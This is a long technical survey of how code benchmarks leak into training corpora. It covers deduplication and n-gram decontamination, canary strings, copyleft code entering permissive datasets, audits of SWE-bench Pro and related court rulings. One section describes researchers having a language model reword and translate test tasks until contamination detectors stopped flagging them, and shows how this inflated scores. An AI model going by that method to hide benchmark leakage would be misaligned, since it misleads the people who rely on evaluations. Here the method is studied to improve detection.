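To find edited copies, a program cuts each file into shingles, which are short overlapping sequences of characters or tokens. It then computes the Jaccard similarity of two files, which is the number of distinct shingles they share divided by the total number of distinct shingles across both. Zhou and colleagues applied the same measure to pairs of tokens. Katzy and colleagues used shingles of seven characters. Nine is usual for prose, but code draws on a smaller set of characters. If shingles were much shorter, unrelated files would look alike because they would share many of them.

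Renaming one variable can greatly reduce this similarity, as in these two versions of a function:

```python
def mean(values):
    return sum(values) / len(values)

def mean(data):
    return sum(data) / len(data)
```

Without whitespace, the first version has 34 different seven-character shingles and the second has 32. They share eight, including `defmean` and `:return`, so their similarity is 8/58, or about 0.14. The similarity is this low because the renamed variable appears three times in two short lines. In a long file, renaming one variable would usually change a much smaller share of the shingles.

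Comparing every pair of files directly would take too long. In lecture slides on data mining, Leskovec (2025) calculates that checking a million documents against one another requires about 500 billion comparisons, which would take five days at a million per second. At that speed, comparing The Heap's 32.7 million files with the 317 million in The Stack's permissive set would take more than 300 years.

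MinHash reduces the work by replacing each file's shingles with a short signature. The program applies a hash function to every shingle and keeps only the smallest result, then repeats this with other hash functions. The Heap uses 128 functions, so each signature has 128 numbers. Researchers call the functions permutations because each one puts the shingles in a different random order.

For any one hash function, the smallest value across two files is equally likely to come from any shingle that occurs in either. The files have the same minimum only if that shingle is in both, so the probability that their minimums match equals their Jaccard similarity. *DafnyBench* (2024), a benchmark for program verification, relies on this property to remove duplicate files. Because of this property, the share of positions at which two signatures agree estimates the similarity. With 128 functions and a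 true similarity of 0.7, the standard error is about 0.04.

Locality-sensitive hashing then avoids comparing every pair of signatures. The program divides each signature into b bands of r numbers and treats two files as possible duplicates if all the numbers match in at least one band. If the files have similarity s, a given band matches with probability s^r, and the chance that at least one band matches is

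1 − (1 − s^r)^b

Katzy and colleagues don't report their values of b and r. For example, 25 bands of five numbers would use 125 of the 128 positions. Files with a similarity of 0.7 would then become candidates with probability 0.99, and files with a similarity of 0.3 with probability 0.06.

The table compares this example with the settings for two recent training corpora. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, whose developers used 26 bands of 11 to remove duplicate web pages. *UltraData-Code* (2026) describes a code corpus built using 17 bands of 15.

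| Similarity | 25 bands of 5 (example) | 26 bands of 11 (Olmo 3) | 17 bands of 15 (UltraData-Code) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| 0.7 | 0.99 | 0.41 | 0.08 |
| 0.8 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.46 |
| 0.9 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.98 |

For some file types, UltraData-Code required two or three matching bands instead of one, which lowers the probabilities further. With the example settings, the search misses few real duplicates but returns more than half of all pairs with a similarity of 0.5. A second check can remove these false matches. For most groups of candidates, Olmo 3's developers computed the actual Jaccard similarity of each pair.

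*LSHBloom* (2024), a paper on removing duplicates from very large collections, expresses the two kinds of error as areas under curves. For a similarity threshold T, they are

false positives = ∫ from 0 to T of [1 − (1 − s^r)^b] ds

false negatives = ∫ from T to 1 of (1 − s^r)^b ds

Software can choose b and r to minimise a weighted sum of the two kinds of error. Katzy and colleagues set T at 0.7 and weighted precision (avoiding false matches) at 40% and recall (finding all real matches) at 60%. Favouring recall suits a test collection because a false match removes one file out of millions, while a missed match leaves leaked material in the test.

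Corpus builders also use the same technique to stop a model from training repeatedly on the same code. For The Stack, Kocetkov and colleagues used 256 permutations and a similarity threshold of 0.85. For The Stack v2, Lozhkov and colleagues lowered the threshold to 0.7, which also catches copies that have been edited more heavily.

Such deduplication leaves at least one file from each group in the corpus, and UltraData-Code kept half of each group. Deduplication can therefore reduce how often a model sees a leaked test, but it doesn't remove the test. This is why hundreds of files with HumanEval prompts remained in The Stack after its builders removed near duplicates.

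### Copies inside longer files

Comparing whole files also misses code pasted into a larger file, which probably explains much of the low leakage rate that LessLeak-Bench reports for HumanEval. If someone copies a file with n distinct shingles into a larger file, which then has m, the similarity of the two files is n/m. This falls below 0.7 once m is more than about 1.4 times n.

One solution is to compare smaller units. *Code2Doc* (2025), a dataset of functions and their documentation, removes duplicates by comparing individual functions. This finds a function wherever it was copied, but the program must first split every file into functions correctly, and this method can still miss copied fragments of a function.

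The sliding window that Riddell and colleagues used avoids splitting files, but it takes a lot of computation. They compared program structure only for the closest text matches, and estimated that searching all of The Stack's Python files for MBPP solutions would take 520,000 hours (59 years) of processor time.

A cheaper solution is to measure how much of the test appears in the training document and ignore everything else in the document. For *daVinci-Dev* (2026), a project to train coding agents, developers joined each HumanEval prompt to its solution and listed every sequence of 13 consecutive tokens. They did the same for each training sample and calculated

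leakage ratio = |G_e ∩ G_x| / |G_e|

where G_e is the set of sequences in the benchmark task and G_x is the set in the training sample. Unlike Jaccard similarity, the ratio is 1 for a complete copy however long the surrounding file is.

### Searching a corpus for known tests

Developers who know which benchmarks they will use can search their training data for those tests. *StarCoder* (2023) removed any code file that contained a solution or docstring (the description at the top of a function) from HumanEval or MBPP. It also searched for docstrings from APPS, questions from GSM8K and prompts from DS-1000. Python had the most matches, with 558 files removed.

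Exact searches of this kind miss small changes in layout, so for StarCoder 2, Lozhkov and colleagues ignored whitespace when matching. However, they did not search some sources, including documentation, where a tutorial could reproduce a benchmark problem.

Most developers now search for n-grams, sequences of n consecutive words or tokens, that appear in both the training data and a benchmark. *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (2025) attributes the method's popularity to its simplicity and ability to handle large corpora. GPT-3's developers counted a shared 13-gram as contamination, and many later projects copied that number. *Seed-Coder* (2025), which presents a family of open code models, describes a stricter filter that removed any training data sharing ten consecutive words with HumanEval, MBPP, LiveCodeBench or several other coding benchmarks.

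The `mean` function illustrates the trade-off in choosing n. Each version has 16 tokens if names and punctuation marks count as one token each. The longest sequence without the renamed variable is five tokens, `): return sum(`. A ten-token rule would therefore miss the copy, while a five-token rule would find it but also match many unrelated functions that return a sum.

Even a 13-token rule can match ordinary code. *CIDR* (2026), which describes a dataset of industrial source code, reports a search for HumanEval and MBPP solutions, including translations into PHP, JavaScript, TypeScript and Rust. The developers removed 907 of 404,720 files, although they concluded that most of the matches were short, generic code and not copied solutions. The PHP translation of one MBPP solution, a common way of splitting a list, accounted for 380 of the removed files.

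Some projects try to limit this damage. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) ignores any sequence that occurs more than 10,000 times in the training data. For other matches, it cuts out the passage with up to 200 characters on each side and keeps the rest of the document, unless the document has more than ten cuts. *MixtureVitae* compares 13-grams after removing common English words and exam instructions. It also ignores sequences that appear in a benchmark's own training questions, which developers may legitimately use.

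### What open developers do now

Olmo 3's developers wrote decon, a program that efficiently searches training data for benchmark tests. It samples n-grams from a training document at regular intervals. When it finds one that also appears in a benchmark, it extends the match in both directions and removes the document if enough of the neighbouring text matches. The first version failed to remove material from SQuAD v2, a reading test, because of a preprocessing error. The developers then changed the program to compare questions, answers and passages separately.

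They used decon on the data for the later stages of training, not on the main corpus, because of evidence that models memorise most strongly near the end of training. This evidence included experiments by Bordt and colleagues in which the effect of early leaks faded. They concentrated on midtraining, which covered 100 billion tokens per run, compared with nearly six trillion in the earlier stage. This saves a great deal of work, but leaves the model exposed to any test that appears in the main corpus often enough to have a lasting effect.

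*K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on six open models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, describes a broader search with a modified version of decon. The developers searched all their training data for 8-token sequences from the test questions. Rare sequences counted for more than common ones, and short test items needed a closer match than long ones. The developers removed the whole document if the score was at least 0.85.

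They had prepared data for 208 benchmarks but removed matches for only 18 on which they report results. This took out 88,625 documents, before they had finished with two of their data sources. General-knowledge tests accounted for most of the matches. The numbers for some of the coding benchmarks are smaller:

| Benchmark | Documents removed |
|---|---|
| Codeforces | 3,730 |
| LeetCode problems | 2,241 |
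| HumanEval tasks in JavaScript | 934 |
| HumanEval+ | 341 |
| MBPP+ | 24 |
| BigCodeBench | 4 |

The list of benchmarks for this search does not include SWE-bench Verified, although the developers report scores on it and trained on GitHub pull requests. Removing known tests doesn't protect a test that the developers haven't listed, so an evaluator who creates a new test from copyleft files can't assume that a model's developers have already searched for those files.

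Developers of coding agents also check the tasks they train on. *Tmax* (2026), which presents a method for training agents that work through a command line, used 13-grams to compare its task descriptions with those in two versions of Terminal-Bench. It found no overlap in its own data and at most 0.5% in the other datasets it checked. Since it compared only descriptions, solutions or tests could still overlap.

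### Canary strings

Benchmark authors can make their files easier to find by adding a canary string, a long random identifier that should appear nowhere else. They ask developers to exclude any document that contains it from training data. BIG-bench, a large collaborative benchmark for language models, helped popularise the practice. A text search for the string is quick and should produce almost no false matches.

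This works only if developers run the search and the string is still in the file. Someone who copies one task from a benchmark into a blog post may omit the string. A canary string also can't mark code that was public before it became part of a test. Adding one to SWE-bench now would not change the project repositories that contain the fixes, or their forks. Likewise, adding one to the files collected in The Heap would leave the originals on GitHub unmarked.

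### Reworded and translated tests

Developers can search training data for a test and still miss altered copies of it. In *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*, Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023) had a language model rewrite benchmark tasks. For code, the model changed the style, names and implementation but kept the behaviour. If a detection method still recognised the result, the model tried again. The researchers also translated HumanEval into five other programming languages.

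They then finetuned two versions of CodeLlama, Meta's code model, on the altered tasks and tested them on the original HumanEval. The table shows the percentage of tasks each version passed with one attempt.

| Material used for finetuning | CodeLlama 7B | CodeLlama 13B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.9 | 36.0 |
| Tasks translated into C | 45.7 | 48.2 |
| Tasks translated into five languages | 59.8 | 67.1 |
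| Tasks reworded in Python | 67.7 | 81.1 |
| Original tasks | 100 | 100 |

GPT-4, then one of the strongest models, scored 67.0. An accidental leak would probably have a smaller effect, because the experiment used concentrated exposure to the whole test set. But the result shows that training on altered versions of test tasks can greatly raise a model's score, even if it has never seen the original wording. The small models that Schaeffer and colleagues trained on MATH could not use their memorised solutions once the problems changed. CodeLlama could already program, which may have helped it apply what it learned from the altered tasks.

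Yang and colleagues also compared ways of detecting altered tasks. For each version of HumanEval, they used 100 pairs of matching tasks and 100 random pairs. The table gives F1 scores, which combine precision and recall. A method that makes no mistakes scores 1.

| Method | Original | Reworded Python | Translated into C | Translated into JavaScript |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared 10-gram | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
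| CodeLlama embeddings | 0.966 | 0.903 | 0.438 | 0.503 |
| General text embeddings | 0.985 | 0.938 | 0.774 | 0.788 |
| Embeddings and a language model | 1 | 0.995 | 0.974 | 0.980 |

The zeros for 10-grams are unsurprising, because the rewriting was designed to get past such filters. Embeddings worked well for reworded Python but much less well for translations. They also need a similarity threshold, and one that suits one subject can give many errors in another.

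The method in the last row, which the researchers proposed, has two steps. For each test task, it uses embeddings to find the k most similar training items. It then uses a strong language model, in this case GPT-4, to check whether each item is a reworded version of the task. With k = 1, as in several of their searches, HumanEval needs only 164 such checks, however large the corpus is. With a small k, however, the search can miss a reworded copy if other items rank above it.

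Using this method, Yang and colleagues found matches for 31 HumanEval tasks, or 18.9%, in a 4 GB sample of The Stack. They found 26 in a 2.4 GB sample of StarCoder's training data, 14 in a 16 GB sample of RedPajama's GitHub code, and 21 in CodeAlpaca, a synthetic dataset of 20,000 examples. Riddell and colleagues happen to report the same figure for The Stack, but the two groups searched different amounts of code and defined a match differently.

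Some of these matches may not be copies. One HumanEval task is to write a function that converts a number to another base, and its solution uses a loop. The match in RedPajama is a function that calls itself and also handles bases above ten. Base conversion is a standard exercise, so whoever wrote the matching function may never have seen HumanEval. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) examines how often such equivalents occur in training data.

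Altered test problems still turn up in training sets. *ReMaRL* (2026), which presents a training method for language models, found a near duplicate of HumanEval task 117 in a 10,000-task version of KodCode, a set of coding problems. The HumanEval task asks for the words in a text that have a given number of consonants. The copy had the same function name and the example "Mary had a little lamb", but a different solution. *ReMaRL* removed it from its data. It also checked the published code of other projects that used KodCode and found no filter for benchmark overlap in at least two of them.

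Some recent projects combine several checks. *Optimsyn* (2026), a method for producing synthetic data, looks for matches using exact phrases, 5-grams and embeddings. *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-8B-Instruct Technical Report* (2025) describes a cybersecurity model whose developers also had a language model assess possible matches. K2-Horizon's developers, by contrast, relied on n-grams for their much larger corpus and acknowledged that this would miss paraphrased or translated tests.

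Developers can sometimes deal with translation in advance. CIDR's search included ready-made translations of its benchmarks. For *MultiSynt/MT* (2026), a corpus in 36 languages, the developers removed tests from the English source text before translating it. Neither method helps an evaluator check whether someone has rewritten a GPL-licensed Java file in another programming language, because there is usually no list of translations to search for.

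### Fixes described in prose

Prose explanations, such as the Django release notes that mention `edit_only`, are also hard to find with these methods. The notes would have a different hash from any code file and might share only the parameter's name with the solution. An embedding search could find them if it used the issue text as its query. But a language model asked only whether the release notes and the test were the same task could correctly answer no.

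For repository repair, developers can exclude material by its source as well as its wording. Besides its n-gram search for HumanEval, daVinci-Dev removed training samples related to SWE-bench Verified. A similar rule for a copyleft project could exclude its issues, pull requests and documentation along with its code. This rule would be harder to apply to a blog post or forum answer that explains a fix without linking to the project.

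## How does copyleft code end up in permissive corpora?

The Stack v2 excludes copyleft code, yet it contained exact duplicates of 30% of the copyleft Java files that Popescu collected. A filter can keep out all copyleft code only if every file has the right licence label and anyone who copies a file passes on its licence. But programmers copy GPL files into projects with other licences, and filters often ignore the licence notices inside files. Some repositories also mix licences, detectors make mistakes, and projects sometimes change licence.

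### Files copied into other projects

*An Exploratory Investigation into Code License Infringements* (Katzy, Popescu and colleagues, 2024) examines datasets used to train existing models for strong copyleft code. It starts from the same survey of 53 models that Popescu used. Many of the models' training datasets were unreleased, but six were free to download.

For comparison, the researchers collected code from GitHub repositories under GPL 2.0, GPL 3.0 or the AGPL. They took up to 10,000 repositories for each of 32 languages, about 35 million files in total. They hashed every file in both collections, without removing comments or whitespace, and counted the dataset files whose hash also occurred in the copyleft set. They also searched the comment at the top of each dataset file for the standard notices of the same licences.

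| Dataset | Files (millions) | Exact duplicates of copyleft files (millions) | Files with a copyleft notice at the top (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Stack | 262.7 | 16.1 (6.1%) | 2.07 (0.8%) |
| RedPajama | 28.8 | 1.6 (5.5%) | 0.02 (0.05%) |
| The Pile | 18.0 | 4.1 (22.8%) | 0.82 (4.6%) |
| CodeParrot | 18.7 | 2.7 (14.3%) | 2.84 (15.2%) |
| GitHub Code | 115.1 | 5.5 (4.8%) | 7.55 (6.6%) |
| CodeClippy | 71.1 | 8.0 (11.2%) | 2.82 (4.0%) |
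| All six | 514.4 | 38.0 (7.4%) | 16.1 (3.1%) |

The paper's abstract describes all six datasets as selected by repository licence, but only The Stack and RedPajama are presented as limited to permissive code. The other four include copyleft projects, so the overlap in those datasets is not evidence of how well licence filters work.

The two filtered datasets have far fewer copyleft notices than the rest, which suggests that their filters removed most of the openly copyleft projects. The filters were less effective at removing duplicates, and The Stack had a higher share of them than GitHub Code, which has no licence filter.

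These percentages are shares of each training dataset. An evaluator needs to know what share of the copyleft code was in the corpus, which is much larger. Kocetkov and colleagues had already removed exact duplicates from The Stack, so its 16.1 million matches should all be different texts. The copyleft set had about 35 million files, so The Stack would have contained at least 46% of them. Some of these files may be too short or generic to make useful tests, since Katzy and colleagues did not filter their copyleft set by length.

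An exact match doesn't show which project copied the file from the other. If a GPL project copied it from an MIT project, the corpus builders were right to treat it as permissive, but the file is still no use for testing models trained on that corpus.

The search also missed any copy with different indentation or without its licence notice, so Katzy and colleagues present their counts as a lower bound.

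### Missing and ignored notices

A project can declare the GPL once, in a licence file in its top folder, and leave its source files without notices. Anyone who copies a single file from such a project gets code with no sign of its licence.

The counts for The Stack suggest that copyleft files often have no licence notice at the top. The dataset had 16.1 million duplicates of copyleft files but only 2.1 million files with a copyleft notice at the top. Even if all of those notices were on duplicates, 14 million duplicates (87%) would have had none. The duplicates match files in copyleft projects character for character, so the matching files had no such notice either. The search covered only comments that begin within a file's first 20 characters, so some files may have had a notice further down. Still, a filter that read the top of every file would probably have missed most of the duplicates.

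Checking individual files for copyleft notices would have caught the two million that had one. They entered The Stack because its filter checked only the repository's licence. Some may not be mistakes, since a notice can mention the GPL while offering a choice of licences.

Filters can also miss notices on proprietary code. One file in RedPajama opens with a company's statement that the code is confidential and that nobody may use or reproduce it without consent. Katzy and colleagues counted 11 million files across the six datasets with wording that seemed to restrict copying but named no strong copyleft licence. That figure is probably much too high. One of their search phrases, "following conditions are met", also appears in the standard BSD licence, so the count may include many permissively licensed files.

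### Tracing copies to their origin

Jahanshahi and Mockus, in *Cracks in The Stack*, investigated where the copied files in The Stack v2 came from. They used World of Code, a research archive that covers the version histories of nearly all public projects and holds more than 26 billion distinct versions of files. They worked in four steps:

1. They used each file's Git hash, which depends only on its contents, to find every project in the archive that contained the same file.
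2. They treated the project with the earliest commit of the file as its origin.
3. They compared this origin with the project listed for the file in The Stack v2.
4. If the two projects differed, they compared their licences.

They did this for the full dataset and for a smaller version prepared for training, which covers 17 languages.

| | Full dataset | Smaller training version |
|---|---|---|
| Files | 582,933,549 | 87,175,702 |
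| Files found in more than one project | 90,303,809 | 9,848,987 |
| Files listed under a project other than the origin | 60,871,173 | 6,084,285 |
| Origin has a restrictive licence, listed project has none | 1,868,500 | 193,358 |
| Origin has a restrictive licence, listed project has a permissive one | 1,024,095 | 92,633 |

The last two rows total 2.9 million files in the full dataset and 286,000 in the training version. Code therefore moves from restrictively licensed projects into corpora meant to exclude it. A search for duplicates alone can't establish this.

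About two thirds of these files came from repositories with no detected licence. BigCode's decision to admit unlicensed code to The Stack v2 may therefore have nearly tripled the number of restrictively licensed files in the dataset. The effect would be smaller if some of the files also had copies in permissively licensed repositories, because BigCode would have admitted those copies anyway.

The 2.9 million files are only 0.5% of the dataset, compared with the 6.1% that Katzy and colleagues found in the original Stack. The share is probably smaller mainly because Jahanshahi and Mockus count only files that began in a restrictively licensed project. They leave out files that began in an MIT project and later appeared in a GPL project, which would be just as unsuitable for a test. An evaluator who takes files from copyleft repositories without checking their history should expect overlap closer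 to the levels in the duplicate searches.

The tracing method can also misjudge a file's licence. Jahanshahi and Mockus assume that a project's licence covers every file in it, so if the earliest public copy of an MIT library is inside a GPL project, they count the library as restrictively licensed. They also can't identify the origin of code written outside public version control. And because they match only identical files, they miss copies edited before the corpus builders collected them.

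### Mixed repositories and detector errors

One repository can contain code under several licences. The Stack v2 labels licences folder by folder, but it detects that borrowed code has a different licence only if that code has its own licence file. If an MIT project has a folder of GPL code that mentions the GPL only in the source files, the folder gets the MIT label.

Mixed licences can also mislead an evaluator who builds tests from copyleft code. Teleport, which makes software for controlling access to servers, publishes its main code under the AGPL. According to Teleport (2023), its client libraries, which other programs use to connect to the software, remain under Apache 2.0. An evaluator who checks only the project's main licence could therefore build a test from Apache-licensed code that a licence filter could let through into the training data.

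Licence detectors also make mistakes, and even a low error rate matters at the scale of GitHub. Copyleft licences accounted for less than 3% of the 137.4 million repositories downloaded for The Stack, or at most about four million. If the detector had mistaken 1% of those for permissive projects, up to about 40,000 copyleft repositories would have entered the corpus. The 1% is hypothetical, as neither study measured how often this happens. Detector errors can also affect an audit. Jahanshahi and Mockus compare licence labels from two sources, and an error in either could make a file appear to have changed licence.

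It may not be clear how a copyleft file got into a corpus. For example, Katzy and colleagues found `kernel.lisp`, the GPL 2.0 file in The Heap's sample record, in The Stack v2 but not in the original Stack. Someone may have copied the file into a repository with no licence, which would explain the difference because only The Stack v2 admits such code. But the licence detector could also have missed the project's own licence file, or the project may have had no licence when Software Heritage archived it. The researchers collected their copy in September 2024, a year after the date of the code in The Stack v2, so the licence they recorded may not have applied to the earlier version.

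### Projects that change their licence

A permissive corpus can include code from a project that is copyleft today, even if the licence filter worked perfectly. Training-side filters use the licence that applied when the corpus builders collected the code, whereas evaluators usually check the licence when they build the test. If the project became copyleft in between, its older code can end up in both the corpus and the test.

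Teleport, for example, is a large project that moved the source code in its core repository from Apache 2.0 to version 3 of the AGPL on 1 December 2023. The code had been open since 2015, so about eight years of versions were under earlier terms.

Element, which makes messaging apps for the open Matrix protocol, announced a similar change on 5 September 2024. Its apps would be under the AGPL from then on, with the GPL as an alternative for the web and desktop versions (Element, 2024). The change also covered `matrix-react-sdk`, which contains the code of Element Web despite being named like a general-purpose library. Element said that its other development libraries would remain under Apache 2.0 and called this one the exception, which implies that `matrix-react-sdk` had been under Apache 2.0 too.

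Both companies had commercial reasons. Element wanted businesses with proprietary versions of its software to contribute their improvements or buy a licence. Other companies that publish their main product as open-source code could make the same choice. This is a particular concern for SWE-bench Pro because Deng and colleagues chose projects that resemble professional software, including business applications and developer tools.

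The table compares the dates of these changes with the dates of the three main versions of The Stack.

| Corpus | Date of the code | Teleport's core code at that date | Element Web at that date |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Stack | By 2022 | Apache 2.0 | Apache 2.0 |
| The Stack v2 | September 2023 | Apache 2.0 | Apache 2.0 |
| The Stack v3 | August 2025 | AGPL 3.0 | AGPL 3.0 or GPL 3.0 |

Suppose Teleport's developers fixed a bug in June 2022. A corpus builder could have collected the fix in September 2023 and correctly labelled it as permissive, because Teleport was then under the Apache licence. An evaluator who looked at the repository in 2025 would see the AGPL and might assume that licence-filtered corpora had excluded the fix. A newer corpus could exclude the current repository and still contain the fix, because a fork made before the licence change may keep the Apache licence file.

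A bug fixed after the licence change is a safer source for a test, although a model may still have trained on most of the surrounding code. However, Teleport kept supporting older branches under Apache 2.0 until their scheduled end of life. If developers applied a later fix to one of those branches, that fix would also be available under a permissive licence.

Teleport and Element Web are both in SWE-bench Pro's public set. Harbor's *scale-ai/swe-bench-pro* (2026), a page for running the benchmark, shows 31 of the 731 tasks, including two from each project. *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (2026) lists another three tasks from Teleport and five from Element Web among those it used. If each project supplies 50 to 100 tasks, as Deng and colleagues say, these two make up 14% to 27% of the public set.

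The number of those tasks at risk depends on the dates of their fixes. The task names appear to include commit identifiers, so an evaluator could look up the dates and remove tasks older than the licence change. Without those dates, relicensing is only a possible route for leakage into these tasks.

### Public copies of SWE-bench Pro solutions

*AgentSeal*, a 2026 post on Hugging Face's forum, presents an audit of the public set. The tool searches public code and indexes of training corpora for material from the tasks. It doesn't test any model, and the post states that finding a public copy doesn't prove that a model trained on it.

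| What the tool looked for | Result |
|---|---|
| Content matching an index supplied with the tool | 12 tasks |
| Source repositories that were probably in The Stack v2 | 76 matches |
| Text from the gold patch in other public repositories | 234 tasks |
| The gold patch in the project's main branch | About 75.4% of tasks |
| Hidden test code in the original pull request | 148 tasks |

The audit covers the first version of SWE-bench Pro. *Re-executing Coding-Agent Evaluations* (Ding, Tong and colleagues, 2026) reports that a second version with 642 tasks became the default in September 2026, so the audit's counts may not apply to current scores.

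The 12 content matches, 1.6% of the tasks, are the most direct evidence of overlap with a corpus, but the post doesn't list the corpora that the index covers. A model's developers may have used different data, and the index may leave out corpora that contain more of the tasks.

The 76 matches come from a Bloom filter, a compact record of which items belong to a set. Each item goes through k hash functions, and each function switches on one bit in a row of m bits. To check whether a repository is in the set, the program looks at the k bits that correspond to its name or other identifier. If all of them are on, the repository is probably in the set. A repository that is really there always passes this check, but another can pass by chance if other items have switched on the same bits. Once the record contains n items, the probability of such a false match is about

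(1 − e^(−kn/m))^k

With ten bits per item and seven hash functions, it would be 0.8%. The post doesn't give the settings for AgentSeal's filter.

The post calls the 76 matches "source repositories", but the public set has only 11 repositories, so it is unclear what the number counts. The tool may have checked the repository once for every task and counted the tasks that matched. In that case, all 76 could come from a single project, since each supplies 50 to 100 tasks. The post doesn't name the matching projects. Teleport is a plausible candidate because its code was still under Apache 2.0 in September 2023, but so was Element Web's. Together the two should supply at least 100 tasks, so relicensing doesn't fully explain a total of 76.

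Even a correct match would show only that The Stack v2 contained some version of the repository. The corpus would contain the answer to a task only if the developers had merged the fix by September 2023 or someone had copied it from elsewhere.

The largest of the three main counts, and the hardest to interpret, is the 234 tasks (32%) whose gold-patch text the tool found in repositories other than the original. The post lists forks, course projects, datasets and tools for running benchmarks as possible sources. Some copies may have appeared only after SWE-bench Pro came out, in which case models with earlier training cutoffs could not have been trained on them. The tool had no merge dates for this audit, so it could not separate these from older copies. The post therefore describes the 234 tasks as evidence that the patch text is publicly available and warns against treating 32% as a contamination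 rate.

The last two rows of the table mostly reflect how Deng and colleagues built the benchmark. They took the gold patches and tests from the projects' own commits, so it's unsurprising that most of the fixes are still in the main branch, and test code should be public for many more tasks than the 148 the tool identified.

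## Do commercial developers leave copyleft code out, and can outsiders tell?

Mislabelled copies matter only if a developer filters by licence, and few developers of current models disclose whether they do. So evaluators have to guess from the developers' legal incentives or look for traces of copyleft code in the models' behaviour.

### What developers disclose

Kotti and colleagues ran into this problem when they measured how predictable code in different programming languages is to language models. They wanted files that the models had not seen, so they took 2,254 files from 881 GPL-licensed projects, which the original LLaMA's licence filter should have excluded. But the 18 models they tested include versions of LLaMA 2, 3, 3.1 and 3.2, not the original, and the papers on those later versions describe no comparable filter.

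Of the 18 models, only the three sizes of StarCoder 2 have a documented licence filter of their own. Kotti and colleagues could not confirm whether GPL code was in the training data of the other 15, which include the 2026 models Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5. Anyone can download the weights of all 18, so publishing a model doesn't oblige its developer to describe the training data.

Many developers of commercial models do not disclose their training data, as Zhao, Chen and colleagues point out in *Keep Evaluation Fair* (2026). OpenAI disclosed more in 2021, when Chen and colleagues described training Codex on public GitHub code and listed no licence filter. Programmers later sued GitHub, Microsoft and OpenAI over Codex and the coding assistant built on it, Copilot. Judge Miller's opinion in *Doe v. GitHub, Inc* (2026) repeats their allegation that the training data included "all available public GitHub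 repositories". The court made no finding on this allegation, but the allegation is consistent with the 2021 paper. Neither the paper nor the opinion describes the data behind OpenAI's current models.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. If a summary listed GitHub as a source but did not give the licences the developer accepted, evaluators still could not tell whether the developer had left out copyleft code.

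In an online discussion of SWE-bench Pro, a commenter who said they had worked on this at Google wrote that the company tries not to train on restrictively licensed code. An anonymous comment is weak evidence. Even if it is accurate, some copyleft code may still get through, as it did in The Stack v2 despite an attempt to exclude it.

### How a copyleft licence could deter a developer

If the law allows an act without the owner's permission, nobody needs the licence for it, and the licence's conditions may not apply. A developer who believes the law allows training on any public code therefore has little reason to treat GPL code differently from MIT code.

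Even if training does need permission, the GPL may not deter companies from training on code it covers. Its duty to share begins only with distribution, so a company could argue that the licence allows it to download the code and train on it. The dispute would then be about what the company does with the model.

If a court decided that a model is a work based on its training code, a company that released the model's weights would be distributing that work and might have to meet the GPL's conditions. A company that kept the weights on its own servers and sold access over the internet might have no obligations under the GPL, though the AGPL could still apply because it covers some network use. On this reasoning, the GPL is a weaker deterrent for closed models than for open ones, but evaluators rely on it more for closed models because they cannot search the training data.

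If a coding assistant reproduces a GPL function and a customer ships it in a closed-source product, the customer may have broken the licence. This gives developers of coding assistants a commercial reason to leave GPL code out of the training data, but they could instead train on it and block output that matches known files. Training only on permissively licensed code doesn't remove the problem, because permissive licences usually require copies to keep the copyright notice.

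In the discussion of SWE-bench Pro, a commenter who identified themselves as one of its authors called the copyleft licence a "best attempt at decontamination" for the public set, and said true decontamination was possible only with the private commercial set. The ICML summary goes further and presents copyleft as a legal restriction on commercial training.

### What courts have decided

*Doe v. GitHub* is the recent US case closest to the question of copyleft, but in September 2026 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, did not decide whether training on open-source code violates the code's licence. The appeal concerned a section of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act that forbids removing copyright information, such as an author's name or licence terms, from a work. The programmers who sued alleged that Copilot sometimes reproduced their code without this information, and their complaint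 included examples of nearly verbatim copies.

The court accepted that the programmers faced a substantial risk of injury but upheld the dismissal of the claim. According to Miller, their allegations showed that Copilot creates new works that never contained the information, which is different from removing it from an existing copy. The court declined to consider the programmers' theory based on the input to the models because they had forfeited it. The appeal did not include two claims for breach of contract.

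In *Victory! Appeals Court Rejects Expansive New Copyright Claim*, written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, Mullin (2026) welcomes the decision as a win for internet users and programmers. He argues that the plaintiffs were trying to turn a narrow provision into a new source of liability. However, the ruling leaves the licence question open, so it gives developers only limited reassurance.

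The other main US dispute is over fair use, which allows some copying without permission, depending on factors such as the purpose of the copying and its effect on the market for the original. Two trial judges in California ruled on it in June 2025. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, the judge held that Meta's training on the plaintiffs' books was fair. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, the judge considered the training separately from Anthropic's storage of pirated books. EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records* stresses that each decision depended on the facts before the court. Law360's *Meta AI Order Offers Novel Question For 9th Circ., Authors Say* reports that the plaintiffs in the Meta case have asked for permission to appeal, arguing that courts have already reached different results.

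On 29 September 2026, the Third Circuit appeals court upheld a ruling that the AI developer Ross Intelligence had infringed copyright by training a legal research tool on headnotes from Westlaw, a competitor. Headnotes are short summaries of points in court decisions. The court also rejected Ross's fair-use defence. Law360's *3rd Circ. Calls Westlaw AI Fight 'Ordinary Copyright Case'* describes the case as the first appellate fight over AI training and fair use.

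The importance of *Thomson Reuters v. Ross* for language models is disputed. The title of Madigan (2026), *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, states the rights holders' view. But Sterne Kessler's *Third Circuit Probes Fair Use in Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence* notes that Ross's tool did not generate text. The tool also served the same purpose as the product whose material it used, while a general coding model differs more in purpose from most of the projects in its training data.

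Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) argues that the court misapplied merger, the rule that copyright does not protect wording when there are very few ways to express an idea. Merger could also matter for code, because many short functions have only a few sensible implementations. It would matter less for the long patches in SWE-bench Pro.

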